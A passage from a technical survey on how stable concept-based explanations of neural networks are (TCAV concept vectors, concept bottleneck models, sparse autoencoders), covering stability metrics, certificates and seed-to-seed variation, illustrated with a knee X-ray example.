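for all x in that neighbourhood. If the concept scores stay the same, the right-hand side is zero, so the weights and the output must stay the same too. Close to x₀, then, nothing in the image can affect the output without also affecting a concept score. Limits based on the distance between inputs offer no such assurance.

But the condition does not limit how much the concept scores themselves can change. In the X-ray example they change by 0.5, so with L = 2 the weights may change by up to 1. An invisible change to the image could then alter both the scores and the weights in the explanation without violating the condition.

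Training can't impose the condition directly, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalise

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

where J(x) holds the rates at which each concept score changes with each pixel. By the product rule, the gradient of f has one part that comes from changing concept scores and another that comes from changing weights. Subtracting the first leaves the second, so the penalty measures how much the changing weights affect the output. It doesn't detect weights that change in ways that cancel out. Suppose two concept scores both stay at 1 while one weight rises as fast as the other falls. The output is constant and the penalty is zero, but the weights have changed and the concepts have not, which the condition forbids.

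On MNIST, an easy task of classifying handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting. On two smaller datasets, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found the expected trade-off between stability and accuracy, although a moderate penalty often improved accuracy.

### Stability relative to the network's own behaviour

A criterion that compares only inputs and explanations assumes that the network handles similar inputs in similar ways. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, show a small network for which this is false. Some of the perturbed points keep their predicted class, but their activations look like those of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change in such a case, and they propose three measures that differ in what they divide by. All three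 start from the relative change in the explanation,

D = ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖

where the division is entry by entry. Relative input stability divides D by the relative change in the input, and relative representation stability divides it by the relative change in the activations. Relative output stability divides it by the absolute change in the logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities. Each measure takes the largest value over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and each replaces a denominator smaller than a constant ε_min with that constant. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

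In the X-ray example, D = √((0.3/0.9)² + (0.4/0.2)²) ≈ 2.03. Narrowing accounts for nearly all of this because its score started low. Swapping the two X-rays gives D ≈ 0.83, so the result depends on which one is treated as the original. In an SAE, most latents are zero for any given input, so the division is undefined without an adjustment.

The measures are more useful together because they help find the cause of an unstable explanation. If the relative change in the activations in the example is 2, the representation measure is about 1, which suggests that the network itself processed the two images differently. If the relative change is only 0.02, the measure is about 100, and the explanation method is the more likely cause. An engineer needs to know the cause, but it makes little difference to the radiologist because the findings on her screen change either way, so a low representation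 score should not reassure her.

CBMs cause two further problems. If the analyst takes the concept layer as the representation, the explanation and the activations are the same numbers, so the ratio is 1 however much the findings change, unless the change is small enough for ε_min to apply. When two sets of findings lead to the same score, as (2, 2) and (1, 3) did in the model that averaged them, the output doesn't change. The denominator is then ε_min, and choosing 0.001 instead of 0.01 makes the explanation look ten times less stable.

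### Changes that should make no difference

The distance between two images is not a reliable measure of whether the difference matters. Shifting a knee X-ray by one pixel alters the brightness along every edge, so the two images can be much more than 0.1 apart although they show the same knee. A limit on the Lipschitz ratio would then allow the findings to change a lot, because the allowed change grows with the distance.

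Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, don't use distance between inputs. They begin with a finite set G of reversible transformations, such as shifts or rotations, that leave the model's output exactly the same. The explanation's invariance is its average similarity to the original over all of them:

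Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), e(x)],  summed over g in G

A score of 1 means the explanation never changes. For lists of concepts marked present or absent, s is the share of entries that agree. With a threshold of 0.5, the findings in the example go from (present, absent) to (present, present), so s is 0.5. For explanations with continuous scores, Crabbé and van der Schaar use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists. In the example, it is about 0.84. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so (0.09, 0.02) would count as identical to (0.9, 0.2).

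The share of agreeing entries can overstate stability when the list of concepts is long. Suppose a model has 100 concepts, five are present, and all five are absent after a shift. The other 95 entries still agree, so the score is 0.95. Jaccard similarity, the number of concepts present in both versions divided by the number present in either, would be 0.

Concept explanations can fail this test even if the model passes it perfectly, because the activations in a convolutional layer shift along with the image. Suppose such a layer has four positions, and a shift changes its activations from (5, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 5, 0, 0). The component along the CAV (1, 0, 0, 0) drops from 5 to 0. If a later layer averages over the positions, it gets 1.25 both times, so the output stays the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that concept explanations are invariant if they use a layer whose activations don't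 change under the transformations, and their experiments support this. Another remedy is to average the explanation over every transformation in G. This average can't change, because transforming the input only reorders the terms.

They recommend this averaging only for invariant models, which limits its use because practical networks are often only approximately invariant. In their experiments, some explanations, mainly feature attributions, lost much of their invariance when the model had lost very little. The shifts they tested also wrap around, so that pixels leaving the image on one side return on the other, which doesn't happen when a patient moves. Random scanner noise doesn't fit the scheme at all.

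### Why stability alone is not enough

An explanation that never changes is the most stable, as Yeh and colleagues point out. Software that printed "bone spurs 0.9, narrowing 0.2" for every knee would have a Lipschitz ratio and a max-sensitivity of zero and an invariance of 1. In a CBM, somebody would soon notice, because constant findings produce a constant grade. But if the software adds the explanation to an already trained network, the grades can be excellent and no stability test will reveal the problem.

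Yeh and colleagues therefore pair max-sensitivity with a second measure, infidelity. They subtract a random change I from the input and compare the resulting change in the output with the change the explanation predicts:

INFD = E[ (Iᵀe(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Suppose an explanation gives a feature a weight of 2. Lowering that feature by 0.1 should then lower the output by 0.2. If the output actually falls by 0.3, the squared error is 0.01. An explanation that stays the same for every input does badly on this measure whenever the true effects differ between inputs. The formula is for features, but the self-explaining network allows a similar test for concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set a concept's weight to zero and check whether the predicted probability drops more for concepts with larger weights.

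An explanation can become more stable without becoming less faithful. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over noisy copies of the input. For gradient explanations of MNIST digits, this cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For a different version of gradient explanations on ImageNet photographs, it cut sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59 and barely changed infidelity (0.25 to 0.24). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed, and that the real conflict is between fidelity at the input itself and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. That conflict matters to the benefit applicant, who wants the reason for the decision on her own X-ray, because an average over noisy copies partly describes altered versions of it.

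A faithful explanation of an unstable network is also unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether this is acceptable depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer tracing an error needs to see every influence, however erratic. Someone using the network to learn about a disease needs the steady influences, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the network. An applicant disputing a decision seems closer to the engineer, because the applicant is entitled to know the reasons that applied, even if they were erratic.

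Under one definition reviewed in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), an explanation is stable if it changes minimally when only unimportant features vary slightly. This allows the changes that faithfulness requires, but to apply the definition, one must already know which features are unimportant to the network, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

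### Different meanings, different representations

Li and colleagues rule out the constant explanation in another way. Their definition concerns SAEs for language models and has two sides. It assumes an ideal map from each text to its meaning, with a distance d_c between meanings and a distance d_z between the SAE's representations. The SAE fails if either of these occurs for some pair of texts:

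- d_c is small but d_z is large (similar meanings, different latents)
- d_c is large but d_z is small (different meanings, similar latents)

An SAE that activates the same latents for every text passes the first test perfectly and fails the second. For whole representations, Li and colleagues define d_z as 1 minus the share of the k most active latents that the two texts have in common. If two of the top five match, d_z is 0.6. The measure ignores how active each latent is within the top k.

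Nobody can compute d_c, however. Li and colleagues replace it with the edit distance d_x, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of tokens (words or parts of words) that turns one text into the other. To justify this, they assume that there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for all pairs of texts,

L₁ · d_x ≤ d_c ≤ L₂ · d_x

Paraphrases are a problem for the left-hand side of the inequality. "There is no narrowing of the joint space" and "Joint width looks normal" are eight word edits apart but mean practically the same thing. If d_c is zero, no positive L₁ satisfies the inequality, and if d_c is tiny, L₁ must be so small that a large edit distance implies almost nothing about meaning.

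The right-hand side of the inequality does not handle negation well. "The fracture has healed" and "The fracture has not healed" are one edit apart but have opposite meanings. A large enough L₂ can accommodate them, but it then allows every one-word edit to change the meaning as much as "not" does, so the inequality no longer supports the idea that a one-word edit is harmless.

A test that relies on edit distance can therefore count an SAE's correct behavior as a failure. If the search for a damaging edit inserts "not", the latents should change because the meaning has. A paraphrase that activates the same latents as the original is a success, despite the large edit distance. Li and colleagues reduce both risks by using unrelated texts as targets and by running a separate test with synonyms. These objections don't invalidate the two-sided condition, but applying it properly requires pairs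 of texts whose meanings someone has compared. Images need the same care, since a small bone spur may occupy only a few pixels while a harmless shift alters thousands.

### What certificates guarantee

A search for the worst case can always miss it. A certificate is a proof that an output cannot change for any perturbation below a stated size, and the method that matters most here is randomised smoothing. The developer adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the classifier on many such copies and takes the most frequent class as the answer. Let pA be the probability of that class and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within the radius

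R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

a result that Zhang and colleagues credit to Cohen and others (2019). Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.3, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is about 0.38.

The proof uses the fact that the noisy copies of two nearby X-rays largely overlap. If the input moves by a distance d, the probability of the top class can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), and that of the runner-up can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). In the example, both limits reach 0.5 at d = 0.38, so the runner-up can't overtake the top class before that point.

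A distance of 0.38 spread evenly over 10,000 pixels is a change of 0.0038 per pixel, roughly one step on a scale of 256 grey levels. Moving the knee by a single pixel could easily exceed that distance. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and it holds with high probability rather than certainty because the developer has to estimate pA and pB from samples. More noise increases R if pA and pB stay the same, but it usually brings them closer together.

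For explanations, the main limitation of this certificate is that it covers only the predicted class. A CBM's grade may be guaranteed to stay at "severe" within the radius while the findings behind it change. Zhang and colleagues also certify how many concepts can flip in their image generator before the smoothed classifier's label changes. A high number means that the label stays the same even when many concepts change, which is not evidence that the explanation is stable.

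Guarantees for explanations exist, mainly for feature attributions. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, certify how many of the K highest-scoring pixels must remain among the top K after a perturbation. Their first attempt, which averaged scaled gradients over noisy copies of the image, gave guarantees too weak to be meaningful on ImageNet. They got stronger guarantees by setting the highest-scoring pixels in each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. A pixel's average then works like a share of votes, so the reasoning behind the formula for R applies. With σ = 0.3, a pixel with 90% of the votes can't fall behind one with 10% unless the image changes by at least 0.38.

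*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper bound on the Lipschitz ratio of SmoothGrad, the method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The bound grows with the network's steepest gradient, shrinks as the standard deviation of the noise, σ, increases, and doesn't depend on the number of pixels. A similar bound should hold for concept sensitivity if an analyst adds the noise to the activations, because a concept activation vector has length 1 and the sensitivity therefore can't change by more than the averaged gradient does. This bound would cover only changes in the activations, however, and a small change in the image can still cause a large change in the activations.

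Sinha and colleagues cite several attempts to learn more robust concepts, including the self-explaining network and work by Huai and others (2022). The penalty in the self-explaining network encourages stability but doesn't guarantee it. In principle, randomised smoothing can certify a CBM's findings too, if the developer treats each finding as a binary classifier (present or absent). Suppose that, with σ = 0.3, the model reports bone spurs in 90% of the noisy copies and narrowing in 60%. The radius is 0.38 for spurs but only 0.08 for narrowing, and the whole explanation is guaranteed to stay the same only within the smaller radius. Each additional finding can reduce that radius further. A finding that the model reports for every image has an unlimited radius, so even a certificate doesn't rule out an explanation that is the same for every image.

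The function f has to compute the grade from these smoothed findings too, or the certificate will cover numbers that don't affect the grade. If f does use them, the guarantee extends to the grade, because f always returns the same grade for the same findings.

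## Repeating the analysis on an unchanged network

Suppose an analyst explains one severe X-ray with a CAV for bone spurs, in a layer with two activations. The gradient of the score for "severe" is (0.6, −0.2). The first fit gives the CAV (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, so a small move towards "bone spur" raises the score. A second fit with another seed gives (0.2, 0.98). The sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.98 ≈ −0.08, so a small move towards "bone spur" now lowers the score. The X-ray, the network and the bone-spur images did not change between fits, so the difference is measurement noise.

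Researchers usually compare two CAVs by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here it is 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees. With a turn of this size, the sign is certain to stay the same only if the gradient lies within 48 degrees of the first CAV or of the opposite direction, and in a layer with thousands of activations most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given CAV. If gradients pointed in all directions equally often, the two CAVs would disagree about the sign for 42/180 of the inputs, or 23%. Real gradients are not spread so evenly, so this calculation is only a rough guide to what a published cosine means for an explanation.

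### The significance test in the original TCAV paper

Kim and colleagues keep a concept only if its average TCAV score over about 500 runs differs significantly from 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of hypotheses, which was two in their case.

The test is easy to pass. The correction lowers an error rate of 5% to 2.5%, so the average score must lie about 2.25 standard errors from 0.5. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √500, so a distance of a tenth of a standard deviation is enough. If the scores follow a bell curve, a concept can count as significant even when 46% of the runs fall on the opposite side of 0.5 from the average. With more runs, the standard error shrinks and an even smaller distance is enough.

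Only the random images change between the runs. If all the bone-spur images came from the oldest patients, each of the 500 CAVs would partly represent age, and the scores could still be very consistent. A meaningless concept may pass the test for the same reason. Thirty images picked at random differ slightly, on average, from all other images. If the same 30 serve as the concept in every run, this chance difference recurs and can move the average score away from 0.5. A stricter check would also fit CAVs for many sets of randomly picked images and compare their scores with those of the real concept.

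The test can also reject a concept that matters. Suppose that in every run, bone spurs strongly raise the score for half of the severe X-rays and strongly lower it for the other half. The TCAV score is then always 0.5, so the analyst drops the concept even though its effect is large and repeatable.

### Fifteen runs on six vision networks

Mikriukov and colleagues measured how well the directions themselves agree. They used three object detectors (YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD) and three image classifiers (ResNet50, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet). For the classifiers, the concepts were stripes, zigzags and dots. For the detectors, an automatic method produced 30 groups of similar patches from photographs of people, and the researchers chose three that they could name: legs, head and torso. To make each example image, they placed one to five patches of a concept on a background of random noise.

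They fitted each CAV 15 times from different starting conditions, with 80 images per concept for training and 20 for testing. Their stability score multiplies two averages:

stability = mean F1 × mean cosine

F1 measures how well the CAV's classifier recognises the concept. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that show the concept) and recall (the share of images showing the concept that are flagged). The negative examples show the other concepts, so a CAV for "head" has to separate heads from legs and torsos. The mean cosine covers all 105 pairs of the 15 CAVs.

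In the seventh of the ten YOLOv5 layers examined, F1 was 0.941 but the mean cosine was only 0.664, which gives a stability of 0.625. Each CAV detected its concept well, yet a typical pair of CAVs for the same concept was about 48 degrees apart, further than the pair in the example above. The last EfficientNet layer had an even higher F1 (0.979) and a lower cosine (0.638). With a few hundred images in a space of many thousands of dimensions, very different boundaries can separate the same points, so checking only that the classifier works would not reveal this instability.

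The analyst can change the number of dimensions. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every position of a grid laid over the image. A layer with 128 channels on a 40 by 40 grid has 204,800 activations, and the CAV needs an entry for each. If the analyst first averages each channel over the grid, the CAV needs only 128 entries. In the first YOLOv5 layer, this averaging raised stability from 0.199 to 0.732, mostly because the mean cosine rose from 0.346 to 0.977. By the rough calculation above, the share of inputs with contradictory signs would fall from 39% to 7%. With averaging, the best layer of each of the six networks reached a stability between 0.876 and 0.915, though its depth varied between networks.

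In the knee example, averaging over positions may prevent a CAV from distinguishing a bone spur on the inner side of the shin bone from one on the outer side, which is a separate finding.

Mikriukov and colleagues also tried the opposite, averaging over channels and keeping the positions. In the last ResNet50 layer, the CAVs then had a mean cosine of 0.976 but an F1 of 0.423. If the three concepts were equally common in the test images, a classifier that flagged every image would score 0.5. These CAVs hardly varied, but they didn't represent the concept. The stability score multiplies the cosine by F1, so it penalises this case, which would look excellent from the cosine alone. However, the product doesn't show which factor is low, so a report should give both.

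More example images also helped. Mikriukov and colleagues compared 20, 40, 60 and 80 images per concept and found that 80 was usually only slightly better than 40 or 60. They recommend at least 40 to 60 in their results section and at least 60 in their conclusion. Some of Kim and colleagues' experiments used 30 images, fewer than either recommendation.

These figures probably make the method look better than it is. The detector concepts came from patches that YOLOv5's layers had grouped, and the researchers kept the clearest groups. Heads and stripes are also large and distinctive. A concept such as a small bone spur might well need more images and still give less consistent CAVs.

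### Unsteady gradients

Even with a fixed CAV, an unreliable gradient can make the sensitivity unreliable. To estimate this effect, Mikriukov and colleagues calculated each sensitivity twice, once with the ordinary gradient and once with SmoothGrad, using 50 noisy copies of the image. For each layer, they compared 1,500 sensitivities in ResNet50 and 2,136 in YOLOv5.

Sensitivities computed with and without smoothing had the same sign in at least 90% of cases in every layer, but their values differed more. In the first ResNet50 layer, without averaging over positions, the total absolute difference was 31.3% of the total absolute sensitivity. In the last layer it was below 1%, and no sign changed. The gradient becomes less steady as it passes back through more of the network to reach an early layer. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that the harm to TCAV is minimal, and they recommend smoothing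 only for early layers because using 50 noisy copies takes over 50 times the computation.

That conclusion is reasonable for TCAV scores but less so for individual explanations. In the first ResNet50 layer, 146 of the 1,500 sensitivities changed sign, 80 from negative to positive and 66 the other way. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the share of positive sensitivities, pooled over the three concepts, moved only from 48.9% to 49.8%. An engineer studying a whole class would hardly notice the difference, but for a person asking about one decision, there is almost a one in ten chance that the sign depends on whether the analyst smoothed the gradient.

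### More random images or more runs

Collecting examples of a concept takes effort, but random images cost almost nothing. It would be convenient if enough of them made the noise disappear. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied what happens when the number of random examples N grows and the concept examples stay the same. They measure a CAV's variance as the sum of the variances of its entries over repeated fits. If every CAV has length 1, this is the same information as the average cosine between independent fits, since

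average cosine = 1 − variance

and the cosine of 0.664 above corresponds to a variance of 0.336.

Wenkmann and Garreau assume that the CAV approaches a fixed limit as N, the number of random examples, grows. Given this and some milder conditions, they prove that its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They prove similar results for several ways of fitting the CAV. In their experiments, they fitted 50 CAVs at each of several values of N between 10 and 300, and repeated this ten times. The variance fell roughly as predicted for images, tables, text, and images combined with text.

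But it did not always fall towards zero. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form a/N + b to their measurements, where b is what would remain with unlimited random examples. The values below are from their curves for the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in one ResNet50 layer.

| How the CAV is fitted | Variance at N = 30 | Variance at N = 300 | Remainder b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
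| Linear support vector machine | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Difference of means | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The difference of means is the average activations of the concept images minus those of the random images. The other two methods search for a boundary step by step. Some of their remaining variation probably comes from randomness in this search, which more images can't remove, and some from slow convergence. The support vector machine is the default in the original TCAV software, but using ten times as many random images barely improved it in this layer. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means, which also takes far less computation.

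The limit that the CAV approaches still depends on the concept images. A different set of 50 pictures of stripes would give a different limit, and adding more random images would not remove the difference.

The variance of each input's sensitivity falls as 1/N, like that of the CAVs, but in most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments the variance of the TCAV score soon stopped falling. *α-TCAV* (2026) also notes that CAVs stabilise with more samples under most realistic ways of computing them, but that the scores do not necessarily stabilise.

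The reason is that TCAV counts signs. Suppose the standard deviation of a sensitivity is 0.1 with 100 random examples and 0.05 with 400. If the limiting sensitivity of an X-ray is 0.1, the chance of getting the wrong sign falls from 16% to about 2%. If the limiting sensitivity is exactly 0, the estimate is positive half the time, however large N becomes. Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs borderline points. If they make up a tenth of the class and change sign together, the TCAV score jumps by 0.1 between runs. Only inputs with a limiting sensitivity of exactly 0 keep the variance up permanently, while those near 0 delay its fall. The experiments stop at N = 300, so they can't fully separate the two effects, but an analyst with a few hundred random images has the same problem either way.

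The size of the jumps varies widely. With the support vector machine, the fitted remainder corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.07 for the ResNet50 scores. For a small network that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts, it corresponds to 0.23 to 0.31. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is enough to change whether "female" appears to count for or against a high predicted income, which is what an auditor looking for sex discrimination would want to know. A small network may be especially prone to such swings because many inputs can share the same gradient and then change sign together.

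Averaging over more runs makes the TCAV score more stable, while adding more images to each run does not. The average of s independent scores has a variance of σ²/s, where σ² is the variance of a single score. With a standard deviation of 0.27 per run, the average of 20 runs has a standard deviation of 0.06, and the average of 500 runs about 0.01. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore suggest dividing a fixed stock of random images among many runs if the goal is a stable TCAV score, and using them all in one fit if the goal is a stable direction. Kim and colleagues' 500 runs produce a stable average, even though the significance test based on it is easy to pass.

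The same arithmetic applies when an engineer retrains a pedestrian detector and wants to know whether its concepts have changed. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.27, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.38, so even a change of 0.7 could be noise. If the engineer averages 20 runs before retraining and 20 after, the standard deviation of the difference is below 0.09, and a change of 0.2 would be hard to attribute to chance.

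An analyst explaining a single X-ray cannot average over a class, but can average the X-ray's sensitivity over many CAVs and report the spread. The two fits at the start of this section give an average sensitivity of 0.14, with one value positive and the other negative. An accurate explanation would therefore state that the analysis does not show whether bone spurs raised or lowered the score. This would be of little use to the benefit applicant, but she would not spend money refuting a reason that came from a random draw.

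### Sparse autoencoders trained again with another seed

Repeating an SAE analysis means training a new SAE on the same network's activations, which can change the list of concepts itself. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. The SAEs used the same data and differed only in their starting weights, yet they shared just 30% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose observed such differences in several layers of three language models, on two datasets and with several SAE designs. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

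A figure like 30% depends on what counts as shared. Latents have no natural order, so number 17 in one SAE may correspond to number 4,012 in another, and the analyst has to pair them up. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, describes a strict rule that compares both directions. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity, separately for encoders and decoders. Two latents count as shared only if both pairings match them and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

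A looser rule compares only the decoders and lets several latents share a partner. Gerasimov and colleagues used this rule, again with a threshold of 0.7, and found that one-to-one matching would have barely changed their results.

In a space with 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so a value of 0.7 practically never arises by chance. A threshold of 0.7 is still lenient for explanations. The two CAVs at the start of this section have a cosine of 0.75 and would count as the same latent, although they give sensitivities of opposite sign.

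Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model. Each had 16,384 latents and used the TopK design with 64 active at a time. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a match. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of those SAEs contained a match and unstable if at most 5% did. They found that 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

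The design of the SAE mattered more. Paulo and Belrose had already found that SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of latents were stable and 0.3% were unstable in an SAE with this penalty and 62 active latents, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for TopK. A third design, JumpReLU, learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents explained 90% of the variance, as much as a TopK SAE with 80 active latents. Only 4% of its latents were unstable, compared with 12% for TopK. An analyst can therefore avoid much, but not all, of the instability without a worse reconstruction.

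### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

When a latent fails to reappear, the new SAE may have missed the information or divided it differently among its latents. To illustrate the second case, suppose part of the network's information lies in a four-dimensional subspace. One SAE might describe it with the axes (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Another might use (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.5, so no latents match, even though both sets span the same space.

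Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. Each SAE's unstable latents were concentrated in a subspace with fewer effective dimensions than the subspace of its stable latents. The main directions of one SAE's unstable subspace also described the unstable latents of the other SAEs well. To check that the mechanism could work, the researchers built artificial data with 80 independent features and 20 that shared two dimensions. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

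The information is present in every run, but this only partly helps someone who wants an explanation, because people name individual latents rather than subspaces. If one SAE has a latent for "bone spur" and another spreads the same information over four latents that also respond to narrowing, the two analyses will describe the same X-ray in different words.

The unstable latents seem to matter less than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, which suggests that many unstable latents respond to spelling rather than meaning. However,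 these are averages, and a rarely active latent, such as one that responds to a rare disease, could still decide an individual case.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any latents were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score highly. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a latent stands for something in the network. Stability is worth measuring even when the labels look convincing, because retraining the SAE can reveal failures that are not apparent from the labels.

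### More consistent dictionaries and a cheaper check

An analyst with several SAEs can combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used those that recurred most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had more stable latents.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) change the training method in *Beyond SAEs*. An ordinary SAE computes all latents in a single step through its encoder, and they suspected that the resulting errors push different runs towards different directions. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder and instead searches for the few latent values that best reconstruct each input's activations with the current directions. It then recalculates these values without the sparsity penalty, which makes them too small, and updates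 the directions. Another penalty discourages latents that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

The tests of ConSDL covered two vision models and two small language models, with three dictionary sizes, three levels of sparsity and three training seeds. After one-to-one matching, ConSDL averaged a cosine of 0.84 between paired directions and a correlation of 0.78 between the values of paired latents across inputs. These results are 17.6% and 35.9% better than the average of six SAE designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% better than the best design on each measure. However, no single alternative did well on both measures, and for explanations the latent values matter as much as the directions, because they determine which concepts the analyst reports for an input.

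One of their comparisons shows how a consistency score can be misleading. Without the penalty on similar directions, the paired directions in one vision model had a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the full method with the same settings. But 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were duplicates, compared with one in the full method. Duplicates make matches easier to find, so the score rises while the dictionary describes fewer distinct concepts.

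On artificial data, where the true directions are known, methods whose results agreed more across seeds also came closer to the truth (a correlation of 0.90 for directions). Choi and colleagues take this as support for using consistency as a proxy for accuracy when the true directions are unknown. But the artificial data consist of sparse sums of fixed directions, as the method assumes, and real activations may not. ConSDL also needs more computation than an ordinary SAE, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters, such as the one Paulo and Belrose used.

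Most analysts will have one SAE and no budget for more. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run which latents would recur. They trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70m, a very small language model. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both other SAEs, and unstable if it had no such match in either. With 64 latents active at a time, 64% were stable, but with 256 only 3% were, partly because most latents were never active.

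They then gave a simple classifier six statistics for each latent, such as how often it is active and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. They measured the classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen stable latent higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.869 with all six statistics and 0.610 with activation frequency alone.

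The best single predictor, at 0.816, was neighbor crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE. Crowded latents were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose different axes. The matches appear to be real, since matched latents were active on the same tokens (with a median correlation of 0.90) and the next-best candidates were not. This makes it less likely that latents in crowded regions were just matched to unrelated directions nearby in the other SAE.

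The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models without retraining. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than guessing, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to that model, which raised the score to 0.772. The test was also somewhat easy, because it left out latents that recurred in only one of the two other SAEs. An analyst could use such a classifier to decide which latents to distrust first, but should still do a second run for any latent that supports a decision about a person or a car.

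Gerasimov et al. and Lim et al. both kept the training data in the same order across seeds. Their stability figures may therefore be higher than two laboratories working independently would get, even if both used the same data.

### Errors that every run repeats

The result of a single run combines the effect the analyst wants to measure, an error that all runs share, and noise that differs from run to run. Averaging over s runs divides the standard deviation of the noise by √s but does not change the shared error. If the bone-spur images come from old patients, averaging 10,000 runs will give a very precise measurement of the combined effect of spurs and age.

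Repeating the analysis reveals the noise only if something arbitrary varies between runs. A provider can fix the seed and obtain the same CAV every time. An authority that repeats the analysis with the provider's settings will then get an identical explanation. This shows that the calculation is reproducible, but not that another, equally good seed would have given the same reason. The difference of means with a fixed set of images has no random step, and neither does a finished CBM, so their results will always be identical, whatever the quality of the explanation.

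Agreement between runs also doesn't establish faithfulness, because every run can find a concept that the network doesn't use. For SAEs, stability and faithfulness are at least somewhat connected, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable latents did more damage than switching off unstable ones. But Lim and colleagues point out that two latents can respond to the same inputs without playing the same part in the model's computation, and that only interventions on the model could show whether they do.

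Even when every fit produces the same CAV, the sensitivity can change with the input. Suppose all 15 fits yield exactly (0.8, 0.6). The first exposure of a knee has a gradient of (0.6, −0.2), which gives a sensitivity of 0.36. If the patient moves slightly before the second exposure and the gradient becomes (0.2, −0.4), the sensitivity falls to −0.08.

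## Experiments that alter images on purpose

An explanation may change by accident when a patient moves between two exposures. Someone who wants to change it can search for the image alteration with the largest effect. Researchers also run such searches, because the largest change they find is a lower bound on how much the explanation can change when alterations stay within a given limit.

The experiments alter either the X-ray being explained or the example images that define a concept. Altering the X-ray affects only the explanation of that X-ray, whereas altering the example images can affect every explanation that uses the concept, because analysts often reuse one set of examples for many networks and classes.

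### Altering the examples of a concept

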